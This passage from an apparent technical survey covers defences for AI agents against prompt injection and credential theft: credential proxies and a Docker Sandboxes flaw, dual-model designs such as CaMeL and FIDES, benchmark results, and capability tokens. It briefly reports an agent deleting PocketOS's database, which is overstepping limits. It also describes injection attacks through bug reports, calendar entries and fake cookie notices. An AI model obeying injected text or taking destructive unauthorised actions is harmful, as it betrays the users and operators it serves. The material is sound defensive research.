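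The alternative is a dedicated tool that makes the call itself. Anthropic's example is a Git tool that takes the agent's commands and passes them to a service on the host, which logs in to the repository. The service already has the key and starts the encrypted connection itself, so nothing has to be decrypted along the way. Someone has to write and maintain a tool for each service, but the agent can request only the operations the tool offers. A decrypting proxy, by contrast, forwards any request to a permitted address unless the operator adds more rules.

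Requests to the model are easier to handle. The operator can give the harness the proxy's address instead of the model provider's, so the harness sends its requests to the proxy in readable form. The proxy adds the key and forwards each request to the provider over an encrypted connection. This takes one setting in Claude Code, but it covers only calls to the model.

### Using a key without having it

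A program that holds a key can copy it as well as use it. A credential proxy prevents the copying. The tokens stolen in the Nx attack worked from the thief's own computer until somebody revoked them. An agent can use a key behind a proxy only through that proxy, so the operator can end the agent's access by shutting down the sandbox, without replacing the key. The proxy can also log every request in one place.

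The agent can still make any request the key permits. Docker's documentation suggests giving the proxy the token that GitHub's command-line program already uses on the developer's computer. If that token can change all the developer's repositories, as such tokens often can, an agent working on one project can change the others too. Docker also makes a stored key available to every sandbox on the machine unless the user limits it to one.

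A proxy might not have prevented the deletion of PocketOS's database either. If the company had kept its hosting token in a proxy that added it to every request to Railway, the agent would never have found the token in a file. But it could still have sent the same deletion request, and the proxy would have attached the token.

A proxy that holds the key outside the sandbox is a confused deputy. It is authorized to use the key, but when a well-formed request arrives from the right sandbox, it can't determine whether the request came from the user's task, a stranger's bug report or a malicious package. GitHub's *Security Architecture* warns that its proxy for model traffic "should not be treated as a separate caller-authentication boundary" for code already running in the agent's container. A package that the agent installs could therefore send its own prompts to the model, at the project's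 expense.

Giving the harness a password for the proxy wouldn't solve this by itself, because other code running as the same user inside the container could probably read the password, as Copilot's shell could read the keys of neighbouring processes. The operator would first need a boundary between the harness and the commands it runs.

OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, which advises companies that run agents' code in their own sandboxes, recommends a credential broker, another name for a credential proxy, for other companies' services. It also warns that a secrets manager, a protected store for long-lived keys, doesn't help if the operator then copies the secret into the agent's environment. But the program that connects the sandbox to OpenAI needs an environment key inside the sandbox, and OpenAI says that code written by the agent can read it. OpenAI therefore limits this key to connecting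 an environment, so it can't authorise any other action, such as a call to the model. The company's application key, which can run the model and manage sessions, stays outside.

| Credential | Can code in the sandbox copy it? | What can that code do with it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model key in GitHub's proxy | No | Send requests to the model |
| GitHub token in Docker's proxy | No | Anything the token permits on GitHub |
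| SSH key on the host, with Docker's forwarding on | No | Log in and sign as the user |
| OpenAI's environment key | Yes | Connect an environment |
| Password in a mounted `.env` file | Yes | Anything the password permits, from any machine that can reach the service |

OpenAI's environment key is the only credential in the table that is both exposed and fairly harmless. A thief could presumably try to connect their own machine to a customer's account, so OpenAI still tells customers to replace or revoke keys when needed. But most companies would rather lose that key than let a hostile program use a developer's GitHub token through a proxy for an hour. What a credential permits can matter more than whether the agent can see it, and a proxy doesn't change what it permits.

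### How Docker's proxy sent keys to the wrong address

A credential proxy also has to decide where each key may go. For about eleven weeks in 2026, Docker Sandboxes had a flaw, CVE-2026-136998, in how it made this decision. Peyton Kennedy, the researcher who found the flaw, describes it in Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*.

The flaw involved kits, which are packaged agent configurations that name the services an agent needs and the addresses that should receive each key. In version 0.43.0, released on 15 September, Docker began asking developers to approve the services and addresses named by third-party kits, and saved the approved addresses. The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) reports that the software never read the saved addresses. It checked only that the developer had approved the service, such as Anthropic, and the proxy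 then sent the key to whatever address the current version of the kit named. An attacker could get a harmless kit approved and redirect the key in a later update.

Kennedy confirmed this with a dummy key and a local test server. Docker showed no new prompt, and the approval remained even after Kennedy deleted the sandbox. The updated kit could also add its own server to the sandbox's egress allowlist without the user's approval, so the network policy gave no protection. The log recorded an allowed connection but didn't show that the proxy had added a key to it.

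The virtual machine worked as intended throughout, and the agent never saw the key, but the proxy's authorisation check failed. The proxy took its permission from the developer and the destination from the kit's author, without checking that the permission covered that destination. Hardy found a similar flaw in the Tymshare compiler.

According to Docker's description, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026), an attack requires that the developer has already approved the service and then launches the modified kit. Built-in kits don't go through this approval, and the flaw affected only third-party kits. Docker also limits kit installations by default to Docker Hub, its public registry, according to the product's security overview. This narrows the sources of a bad update but doesn't stop an attacker who publishes on Docker Hub.

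IT之家's *请升级：Docker沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响OpenAI、GitHub等AI服务* (2026) lists the thirteen built-in services that shared the faulty code: Anthropic, Copilot, Cursor, Devin, Droid, GitHub, Google, Groq, Mistral, Nebius, OpenAI, OpenRouter and xAI. Kennedy tested only the Anthropic service. The research covered sandboxes on the developer's own computer, and nobody has established whether Docker's cloud sandboxes ever had the same problem.

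Kennedy and Docker disagree about the flaw's severity. Under the newest version of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS 4.0), which runs from 0 to 10, Kennedy scored it 6.9 and Docker scored it 5.6, both medium. Kennedy also scored it 8.2, or high, under the older version 3.1, after correcting an initial 9.3. That correction was reasonable, because the attack relies on the developer fetching a malicious kit rather than on an attacker reaching the computer over the network.

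Docker's 4.0 score includes the loss of the key but no damage to other systems, while Kennedy's also includes harm to the account that the key opens. Kennedy's approach seems better, since nearly all the harm from a stolen key happens at the service that accepts it. A thief could run up charges on a model account or, with a suitable GitHub token, change the victim's code.

Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0, released on 30 November 2026. The proxy now sends a key only to addresses that the developer approved, with separate lists for API keys and sign-in tokens. An approval that lists no addresses counts as missing, and a kit that requests a new address triggers a new prompt. No one had reported an attack when The Hacker News published its article on 1 December.

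SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) advises users to upgrade, review their earlier approvals and replace their keys if they see suspicious activity. That activity may be hard to recognise in a log that doesn't record the keys. A developer who ran a third-party kit during those eleven weeks could check the log for unfamiliar destinations, but replacing the keys anyway takes little effort and is more reliable.

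Docker had published two other flaws in the same proxy on 8 October, both listed in stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes*. In one, CVE-2026-105452, the proxy removed only the placeholders it recognised, so hostile code could send its own credential alongside the real one. The service might then treat the request as coming from the attacker's account, and the attacker could read the data in it. The attack on Cowork through Anthropic's API had a similar result. To prevent this, a proxy must remove every credential the sandbox supplies before it adds the real one.

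The other flaw, CVE-2026-105570, affected sign-ins. The proxy was supposed to hide the new tokens in the service's reply, but its check of the site's name was case-sensitive, even though capitalization makes no difference in hostnames. Hostile code could exploit this to receive the real tokens if the user completed the sign-in. The remedy is to ignore case when comparing names. The stack.watch entries don't give the version in which Docker fixed either flaw.

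The proxy is still a reasonable idea despite three such flaws in two months, because each one needed particular conditions, whereas a key in the sandbox's environment is available to any code that looks for it. But moving the keys into one program makes that program's mistakes more serious, and its developers have to make it check the credential, the destination and the approval together on every request.

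### The three keys in the bug-sorting job

The model key is the easiest credential to move out of the sandbox. The maintainers can put it in a proxy that accepts only requests to the model, then point the harness at that proxy. A hostile package in the sandbox could still send prompts and run up a bill, so the proxy should also limit the number or cost of requests in each run.

A general proxy is a poor choice for the repository token. If it added the token to every request to GitHub, an agent that followed instructions in a bug report could do whatever the token allowed, perhaps even start the publishing job, as the attacker on Nx apparently did. A dedicated tool outside the sandbox is safer, because it can limit the agent to labeling and replying to the report that started the run. A token valid only for issues would limit the damage if the tool had a bug.

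The package-publishing key shouldn't be in the proxy, because the agent could then use a key it otherwise couldn't reach.

With this arrangement, an injected instruction can't steal a key, change the code or publish a release, as long as the proxy, the tool and the sandbox work correctly. The project is open source, so a reply can reveal little that isn't already public. In a private project with outside users, a reply could still reveal source code or a password from a settings file.

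The agent can also misuse the two operations it has, labeling reports and posting replies. It might mark a serious security report as a duplicate, or post a reply in the project's name that sends users to a malicious download. The tool would accept both because they are permitted operations. The tool could refuse links to unfamiliar sites and limit the agent to one reply per report, but neither rule would prevent a false duplicate label. A maintainer could check each duplicate label before it is applied, but would then be doing much of the sorting by hand.

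## Can splitting the work between two models contain an agent?

A narrow tool can limit the bug-sorting agent to labels and replies, but a stranger's report still influences which label the agent adds and what it writes. Another way to contain an agent is to keep the stranger's text from the model that chooses the actions. This leaves the credentials where they are and tries to stop an outsider from deciding how the agent uses them.

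### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting the work between two models in a personal assistant that reads its user's email. A privileged model takes the user's request, plans the work and calls tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and Willison assumes that an attacker could take it over at any moment. A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools, stores the results and gives the privileged model only the names of those results.

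Willison's own example is a request to summarise an email. The bug-sorting job could work in the same way:

1. The maintainers ask the privileged model to label the newest report and reply with a short summary.
2. The privileged model asks for the report. The controller fetches it, stores it as `$VAR1` and gives the model only that name.
3. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to classify `$VAR1` as a bug, a feature request or a duplicate.
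4. The controller checks that the answer is exactly one of those three terms, then passes it to the privileged model, which calls the labelling tool.
5. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The quarantined model writes one, and the controller stores it as `$VAR2`.
6. The privileged model calls the reply tool with `$VAR2` as the text, and the controller fills in the summary as it posts the reply.

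If the report contains an instruction to collect the machine's keys, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't run anything. The controller can hold the repository token, since neither model needs to see it.

An attacker can still influence the summary, so Willison would let an assistant show only links that match an approved list. The design also relies on the user's request being genuine, so it wouldn't have helped the employee in Anthropic's test who pasted a hostile prompt into Claude Code.

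Willison calls the proposal "pretty bad" because it makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use. A single programming mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model would undo the protection.

### How CaMeL tracks data

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind identify another gap. Willison (2025) reproduces their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at a meeting, and the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model can plan this without reading the notes, but the quarantined model has to find the address in them. An attacker who can put text in the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address. The assistant then follows the correct plan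 but sends the document to the attacker.

Debenedetti and colleagues' system, CaMeL, deals with this by keeping track of where each piece of data came from:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. For Bob's document, the program reads the notes, asks the quarantined model for the address and the document's name, fetches the document and sends it.
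2. A custom interpreter runs the program. It treats the quarantined model as a function that has to return a value in a set format, such as an email address.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels, so the interpreter knows that Bob's address came from the notes.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

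A policy might let the assistant send email only to an address from a trusted source. The address in the notes would fail this test, and the assistant could ask the user to approve it. Another policy might check whether the recipient is already allowed to read the document, which would block the attacker's address but not Bob's real one.

The capabilities in CaMeL (short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning") are labels on data. They differ from the capability tokens Hardy recommended, which give their holder permission to do something. A CaMeL label grants no permission by itself and is only an input to the policy's decision.

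*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses machine-checked definitions to compare dual-model agents with and without such labels. Without them, the quarantined model can copy a user's private notes into an answer that the agent then sends to someone else. Labels prevent this no matter how the quarantined model behaves, but in that example they also stop the agent from sending an honest reply.

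CaMeL checks a tool call only when the program reaches it, so a job can fail after doing much of its work. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole program before it starts. This check can enforce rules about the order of steps, such as requiring approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. If a program breaks a rule, the planner gets an explanation and can try to fix the program. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

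CaMeL can also improve privacy. The company that runs the privileged model sees the user's request but not the files, and a smaller quarantined model could run on the user's own computer.

### FIDES and the simpler patterns

CaMeL's planner writes its whole program before seeing any results. FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft, plans one tool call at a time. Its labels can record who may read a piece of data and who might have written it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, x and y, the labels combine as follows:

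readers(xy) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

writers(xy) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

If Ann and Bob may read one file, and Bob and Carol may read another, only Bob may read a summary of both. Anyone who could have written either file could have influenced the summary.

FIDES passes trusted tool results to the planner and replaces untrusted ones with variables. The planner can query a quarantined model about a variable's contents or read them directly. If it reads them directly, FIDES marks the conversation as untrusted, and the policy then blocks sensitive tool calls, such as those that send money.

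Sometimes the planner needs only one fact from an untrusted text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, which limits an attacker's influence on the planner to one bit. A policy can permit that level of risk and still block free-text answers.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025), which shares some authors with CaMeL, describes six designs, including the dual-model pattern. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

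| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Which permitted action it picks, if the attacker can influence the request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | The content of those calls, such as the text of an email |
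| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a tightly restricted answer | The answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual LLM | A quarantined model reads the data, and the planner handles the results by name | The results themselves |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | The data that the program processes |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | The action or search that the request led to |

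Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can be reliably safe while they depend on current kinds of language model, and recommend building agents for particular applications instead. The bug-sorting job suits this approach because the maintainers know in advance which operations it needs.

A coding agent is harder to restrict. In the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues considered, a quarantined model converts outside documentation into a strict list of functions, with names limited to perhaps 30 characters. The conversion will probably remove any injected instruction, but it will also remove the explanations and examples that make documentation useful.

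### How much work still gets done

Most of the evidence comes from *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack cases in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel applications. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" the benchmark. Later tests support them on security, but CaMeL failed many of the ordinary tasks. In an adapted run reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), none of the 629 attacks succeeded, and CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks. SecureClaw, the rival system the paper introduces, completed 59.

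In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) measured how much of this drawback comes from CaMeL's policies. They ran the 16 banking tasks three times each, with the policy checks off and then on. Some attack runs didn't finish, and the table leaves them out.

| Model | Tasks completed, checks off | Tasks completed, checks on | Successful attacks, checks off | Successful attacks, checks on |
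|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 1 of 240 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 4 of 382 | 0 of 357 |

The checks reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half and stopped only a few attacks, because planning in advance had already blocked the rest. In about two-thirds of the attack cases, the attacker needed a tool call that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. Even so, a bank could hardly accept five successful attacks in 622 attempts.

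Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, always enforces its labels and still completed 36 of the 48 task runs with GPT-5.2. Its planner can decide in advance to let a sensitive tool use a particular piece of untrusted data. An outsider can't influence that decision but can still influence the data. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both on a task that told the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it.

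Costa and colleagues tested FIDES against an ordinary agent that read all its data directly. The next table gives the percentage of tasks completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack. Its last column gives the share of tasks that are data dependent, meaning the agent must know what the data contains to choose the right tool calls.

| Application | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks | Data-dependent tasks |
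|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent, but none succeeded against either system once checks were added. This result excludes a few cases that Costa and colleagues thought the benchmark had misjudged. The checks also reduced the amount of work completed, and FIDES recovered some of that loss everywhere except in the travel tasks. There, the policy allowed many tools even after the agent had read untrusted text, so hiding the text helped little, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. Using OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, raised FIDES's travel score to 68%.

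Newer models change the trade-off. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Running each agent under CaMeL cut the average success rate across five models from 12.9% to 0.2%. GPT-5.5's perfect score may be due more to weak attacks in the benchmark than to the model's resistance. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every frontier model tested.

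On a second benchmark, about managing industrial equipment, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss was 13.4 points. The tests ran CaMeL without any security policies, so a real deployment would probably complete even fewer tasks. Developers also had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance, because the planner has to write code to handle results it has no access to. That is tedious, but they need to do it only once for each tool.

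### Agents that use a screen

Planning ahead is especially difficult for an agent that works by looking at a screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL and FIDES for such agents. In the CaMeL version, the planner writes a program with branches for situations that might arise, such as a cookie notice covering the page. A quarantined model looks at the screen, and its answers determine which branch the program takes. These programs averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 tool calls on AgentDojo.

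Foerster and colleagues say their design retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. They measured this on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without the defence, and counted a task as completed if the agent succeeded in any of five attempts. On the first attempt, the agent completed 28%. That is closer to what a user would experience, since a user with five attempts would have to work out which had succeeded.

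The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, and the FIDES version used 29.6 times as many. FIDES uses more because it resends the full history to the planner at every step.

### Wrong content and borrowed instructions

A plan fixed in advance limits which actions the agent takes, but an attacker can still change their content. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. Text hidden in a calendar entry can change what the email says but can't add a second recipient. In the bug-sorting job, the controller would still accept a false "duplicate" label, because "duplicate" is on its list of allowed answers.

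Separating the data can at least limit the damage. If a recruiter's system gives each CV to its own quarantined model, a candidate who hides instructions in a CV can raise their own score but can't lower anyone else's.

Foerster and colleagues found a similar problem with screenshots. They put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the quarantined model reported it as real. The program then followed the planner's branch for cookie notices and clicked the fake one, which led to the attacker's site. They tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to check, but versions of their attacks got past both. They still see value in the design, because the attacker can only choose among actions already in the plan.

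Data-dependent tasks are a more basic difficulty. Someone who asks an agent to complete today's to-do list, or to pay a bill using the instructions in a file, wants it to act on the text it reads. According to Garby and colleagues, one of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation was a payment of this kind, which the CaMeL paper excludes from the threats it covers. That exclusion is reasonable, because a label that records where a file came from can't distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one. But people will want agents to pay bills, so a deployment needs another check, such as a list of approved payees.

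A capable planner can also undo the separation while carrying out a user's request. In two of Garby and colleagues' CaMeL runs without policy checks, the user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program that read each instruction and called the matching tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose the agent's actions.

The pattern also helps little when the planner itself makes a mistake. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) says these systems usually assume that the user, the planner's model and the tools are trustworthy. No attacker misled the agent that deleted PocketOS's database, so hiding untrusted text from its planner would have made no difference. A policy that required approval for deletions might have stopped it.

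### Leaks that the labels miss

An agent's behaviour can reveal a secret even if the agent never sends it. If an assistant visits a clinic's website only when a private email mentions an illness, the site's owner can learn something from the visit. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) argues that existing defences largely overlook leaks through ordinary web activity like this.

FIDES tracks the data that goes into a tool call, but an observer may also learn private information from the order of the calls, their timing or the size of network messages. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES doesn't prevent these leaks. They argue that a stricter rule would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read something private, which would make most assistants useless.

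Garby and colleagues found two leaks in CaMeL's own code. One occurs when a program changes a variable only if a secret condition is true. CaMeL labels the variable as secret only if the change happens, but an unchanged value also reveals that the condition was false. An outsider can't write the program, so an attack would depend on the planner happening to produce suitable code.

The other leak comes from the loop that lets CaMeL retry after a program fails, which is outside the interpreter that tracks the labels. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each failure can reveal one bit of it, and enough retries could reveal all of it. To limit this risk, CaMeL censors what the planner learns from a failure, though this gives no formal guarantee. Randori avoids the problem by developing its program on made-up data until it works, and only then running it on the real data.

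Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include CaMeL co-author Ilia Shumailov, respond to both criticisms. Their version never retries, so it doesn't have the second leak. They accept that it inherits the first, and say improving the interpreter is important future work.

### Other agents and the shell

CaMeL's labels protect data only while its interpreter is handling that data. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that this protection can fail when several agents, each protected by CaMeL, work together. A user asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applications from a database that contained an injected instruction. The coordinator kept the summary from its own planner but included it in a request to a messaging agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also followed the injected instruction and emailed the applicants' details to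 an outside address.

The boundary between the agents failed because untrusted data became a trusted instruction when it crossed. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving each request separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output and keeps the labels on data passed to the next agent. No attack in their benchmark succeeded after this change.

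A shell creates a similar gap. CaMeL can check a command before it runs and label the output afterwards, but the command runs outside the interpreter. A single tool call might read a private file, combine it with a stranger's text and send the result over the network. Limiting the agent to a few commands doesn't necessarily help. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an agent restricted to finding and moving files could still move sensitive ones to a public network drive.

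*Flowsh* (2026) describes a shell that tracks where data comes from and where it goes. Agents completed 88.2% of a set of knowledge tasks when exceptions to the shell's policy could be approved, but only 58.8% when the shell blocked every violation. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, they completed 67.8% and 61.8% respectively.

Approvals only work if people pay attention to what they are approving, as Claude Code's permission requests showed. The CaMeL paper says that CaMeL has not solved prompt injection, partly because users have to write and maintain the policies and may tire of approving exceptions.

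An operating-system sandbox restricts what a command can do as it runs, but it can't check the content of a permitted action. In an example from *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a sandbox allows email, so an injected instruction can still make the agent send private data in a plausible message. CaMeL can block that message because it tracks where the data came from.

The bug-sorting job doesn't need a shell. The maintainers could write its short program themselves, have the quarantined model choose a label from a fixed list, and use a template for the reply. If they later want the agent to reproduce bugs by running code from the reports, they should run that code in a separate sandbox with no keys or network access, and treat the output as untrusted text.

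## Can capability tokens replace ambient authority?

Keeping a stranger's text away from the planning model doesn't limit what the tools may do. In the bug-sorting job, the controller may hold a repository token that works on every issue throughout the session. Hardy proposed capabilities as a remedy for the confused deputy, and several recent systems for agents issue them as tokens. Each token permits certain operations on a certain resource, and a program must present a suitable token with each request.

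The table compares an ordinary access key with a token that the maintainers might issue for a single bug report.

| | Ordinary access key | Capability token |
|---|---|---|
| What it names | Often a whole account or repository | Report 412 |
| What it permits | Every operation open to the key | Adding one label and posting one reply |
| What it forbids | Only what the account can't do anyway | Everything else |
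| When it expires | At the end of the session, or when someone revokes it | After ten minutes, or once the agent has used it |
| What its holder can pass on | The whole key | A copy with more restrictions |

### One token, narrowed twice

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token whose permissions the holder can narrow without contacting the service that issued it. A macaroon contains a random identifier, a list of conditions called caveats, and a signature. The signature is a short code that a function called HMAC computes from a secret key and a piece of text. Nobody can produce the code without the key, or work out the key from the code.

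Their example is a storage service that keeps data in numbered chunks. The service has a secret key, K, and issues a token for all the chunks. A holder then narrows the token to chunks 100 to 500, and narrows it again to reading only:

1. signature A = HMAC(K, random identifier)
2. signature B = HMAC(signature A, "chunk ∈ {100..500}")
3. signature C = HMAC(signature B, "operation == read")

The final token carries both caveats but only signature C. Its holder can add another caveat by using signature C as the next key. Removing the read-only caveat would require signature B, which the holder doesn't have. For each request, the service recomputes the chain from K and checks the request against every caveat. It would let the holder read chunk 200, but not write to it or read chunk 600.

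A caveat can also set an expiry time or require the request to come from a particular network address. A third-party caveat requires proof from another service, for example that a user has logged in. The maintainers of the bug-sorting job could use one to require a person's approval before the agent marks a report as a duplicate. However, only the issuing service can verify an HMAC-based macaroon, because verification requires K.

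Many services issue access tokens through a standard called OAuth. According to *AIP* (2026), a proposal for an agent identity protocol, only the authorization server can narrow an OAuth token's permissions, so an agent that hands part of a task to another must either request a new token or pass on its own broad one.

*CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) used macaroons to avoid that extra request in teams of agents. Adding a restriction took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 0.30 for an OAuth exchange. This hardly affects overall speed at present, because the language model took up about 10 of the 10.8 seconds in an average request. The services still contact a central server to verify each token. The main benefit is that an agent can narrow its token at every handover without asking anyone.

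### Who issues the grant

Four systems from 2026 apply capabilities to individual tool calls. Two rely on rules that a developer writes in advance, and two have a language model propose the permissions.

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system of the same name in which the developer writes a policy for the whole application. When the model proposes a tool call, a policy engine checks the call and issues a signed token for it. A separate gateway checks the token before forwarding the call. In a sample policy for a bank, the token for sending money allows one transfer within 30 seconds. The agent must already have permission to check the balance, and it must give an approved purpose, such as paying a bill.

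A purpose that the model supplies itself proves little. A stronger check requires the recipient to appear in trusted text, such as the user's request. If a malicious transaction record contains an instruction to pay someone else, the policy engine blocks the payment because the recipient's name appears only in the record. An agent can pass a token to another agent in the same session, but the copy can't cover a different resource, last longer or allow more uses than the original.

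AgentCap also gives each agent a trust score, which starts at 0.8 by default and falls by 30% after a refusal. The sample payment rule requires a score of at least 0.8, so a single refusal would block further payments. At the default recovery rate, the agent would need 79 normal actions to qualify again. An attacker who couldn't redirect a payment might therefore still prevent legitimate ones.

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) deals with permissions that remain after an agent has finished the part of a task that needed them. A system called Portico reads a contract for each task, which lists the files the agent starts with, those it may request later, and the events that end each grant. In one example, a coding agent adding a timeout setting starts with one source file and its test, then finds it needs a second source file. Portico's monitor grants access to that file and withdraws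 it when the tests pass. The monitor runs the tests itself, so the model can't end or extend a grant by claiming to have finished.

*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes IntentCap, in which the user's request sets the limits and an untrusted model proposes a short-lived permission, or lease, for each action. A deterministic checker decides whether to grant the lease, and each part of the lease must come from a source allowed to supply it. A tool's output can supply data, for instance, but only the user can choose a destination. If a user asks for tables from two PDFs and an issue in a named repository, text from the PDFs can go into the issue but can't change which repository the issue is filed in.

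*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) has a model write the permissions before the agent starts. This model receives only the user's request and trusted tool descriptions. ToolFence's capabilities permit actions, unlike CaMeL's, which are labels on data. A deterministic monitor checks the arguments of every call, including where sensitive values came from. If the agent needs a permission that the first model left out, a separate model reviews the request and may grant it. The monitor then checks the call again.

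### Attacks stopped and tasks completed

AgentCap and ToolFence have the most direct evidence, because both ran complete agents with and without the defence. In the table, ASB tests malicious tool results and poisoned memory, MCPTox tests poisoned tool descriptions, AgentLAB tests attacks spread over many steps, and InjecAgent tests harmful actions and data theft.

| System and model | Benchmark | Successful attacks, without | Successful attacks, with | Tasks completed under attack, without | Tasks completed under attack, with |
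|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCap, GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 45.63% | 5.09% | 73.61% | 74.88% |
| AgentCap, GPT-5.4 | AgentDojo | 33.23% | 0% | 75.68% | 75.04% |
| AgentCap, GPT-4o | InjecAgent | 23.24% | 8.63% | 74.10% | 69.92% |
| AgentCap, GPT-5.4 | InjecAgent | 11.95% | 0% | 72.96% | 69.92% |
| ToolFence, Qwen3-max | AgentDojo | 21.2% | 0% | 55.2% | 62.1% |
| ToolFence, Qwen3-max | ASB | 40.2% | 4.2% | 46.3% | 48.4% |
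| ToolFence, Qwen3-max | MCPTox | 38.1% | 6.1% | 43.4% | 56.2% |
| ToolFence, Qwen3-max | AgentLAB | 76.3% | 29.4% | 35.1% | 50.3% |

AgentCap and ToolFence faced different attacks and used different models, so their figures don't show which is better. Even with no attack, AgentCap reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks completed by 3.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and 7.2 for GPT-5.4, and ToolFence reduced it by 2 points for Qwen3-max.

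No AgentDojo attack succeeded against either ToolFence or CaMeL with Qwen3-max, but ToolFence completed 64.3% of ordinary tasks, compared with 43.1% for CaMeL. On a sample of 200 cases, ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as an undefended agent, while CaMeL took 12.95 times as long.

AgentCap may work somewhat less well in practice than it did in testing. Suresh and Gao fixed their policies before testing and didn't write rules for particular attacks. But they wrote the policies from the benchmark's own task descriptions, and a developer seldom knows every task in advance. They also ran each test only once and didn't try attackers who adapt to the defence.

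Santos-Grueiro tested Portico mainly with Qwen3-Coder 30B. In scenarios with tempting but forbidden resources, an agent with full access broke the contract in every run, and one with a fixed allowlist did so in 82%. Portico prevented violations in all 85 runs. On coding tasks that needed extra files, Portico completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 for the allowlist. A version of Portico that couldn't grant additional access completed 21%.

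To measure the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a system that issued the same permissions but never revoked them. Both completed all ten test runs. Afterwards, the comparison system let the agent reuse an old permission in all ten runs, while Portico refused every time. In a separate test of six forbidden writes, the comparison system allowed all six and Portico allowed none. These results confirm that revocation works, but not how often an agent would try to reuse an old permission on its own.

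Revoking access can also keep agents from finishing tasks. In additional tests on real software projects, Portico completed 31 of 42 combinations of task and model, while the system that never revoked access completed all 42. Some contracts withdrew a permission too soon, and some agents didn't ask for it again.

The evidence for IntentCap is more preliminary. Zheng and colleagues replayed recorded events from four benchmarks, and the checker accepted none of the unsafe actions among 3,746 security-sensitive events. It also passed 2,554 of 2,556 checks on legitimate actions. When they treated all four sources of information as equally trusted, the checker wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused. This supports the rule that each source may fill only certain fields. But a replay can't show whether a live agent would finish its work, and Zheng and colleagues haven't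 yet tested adaptive attacks or measured delays.

### What an agent can do around its tools

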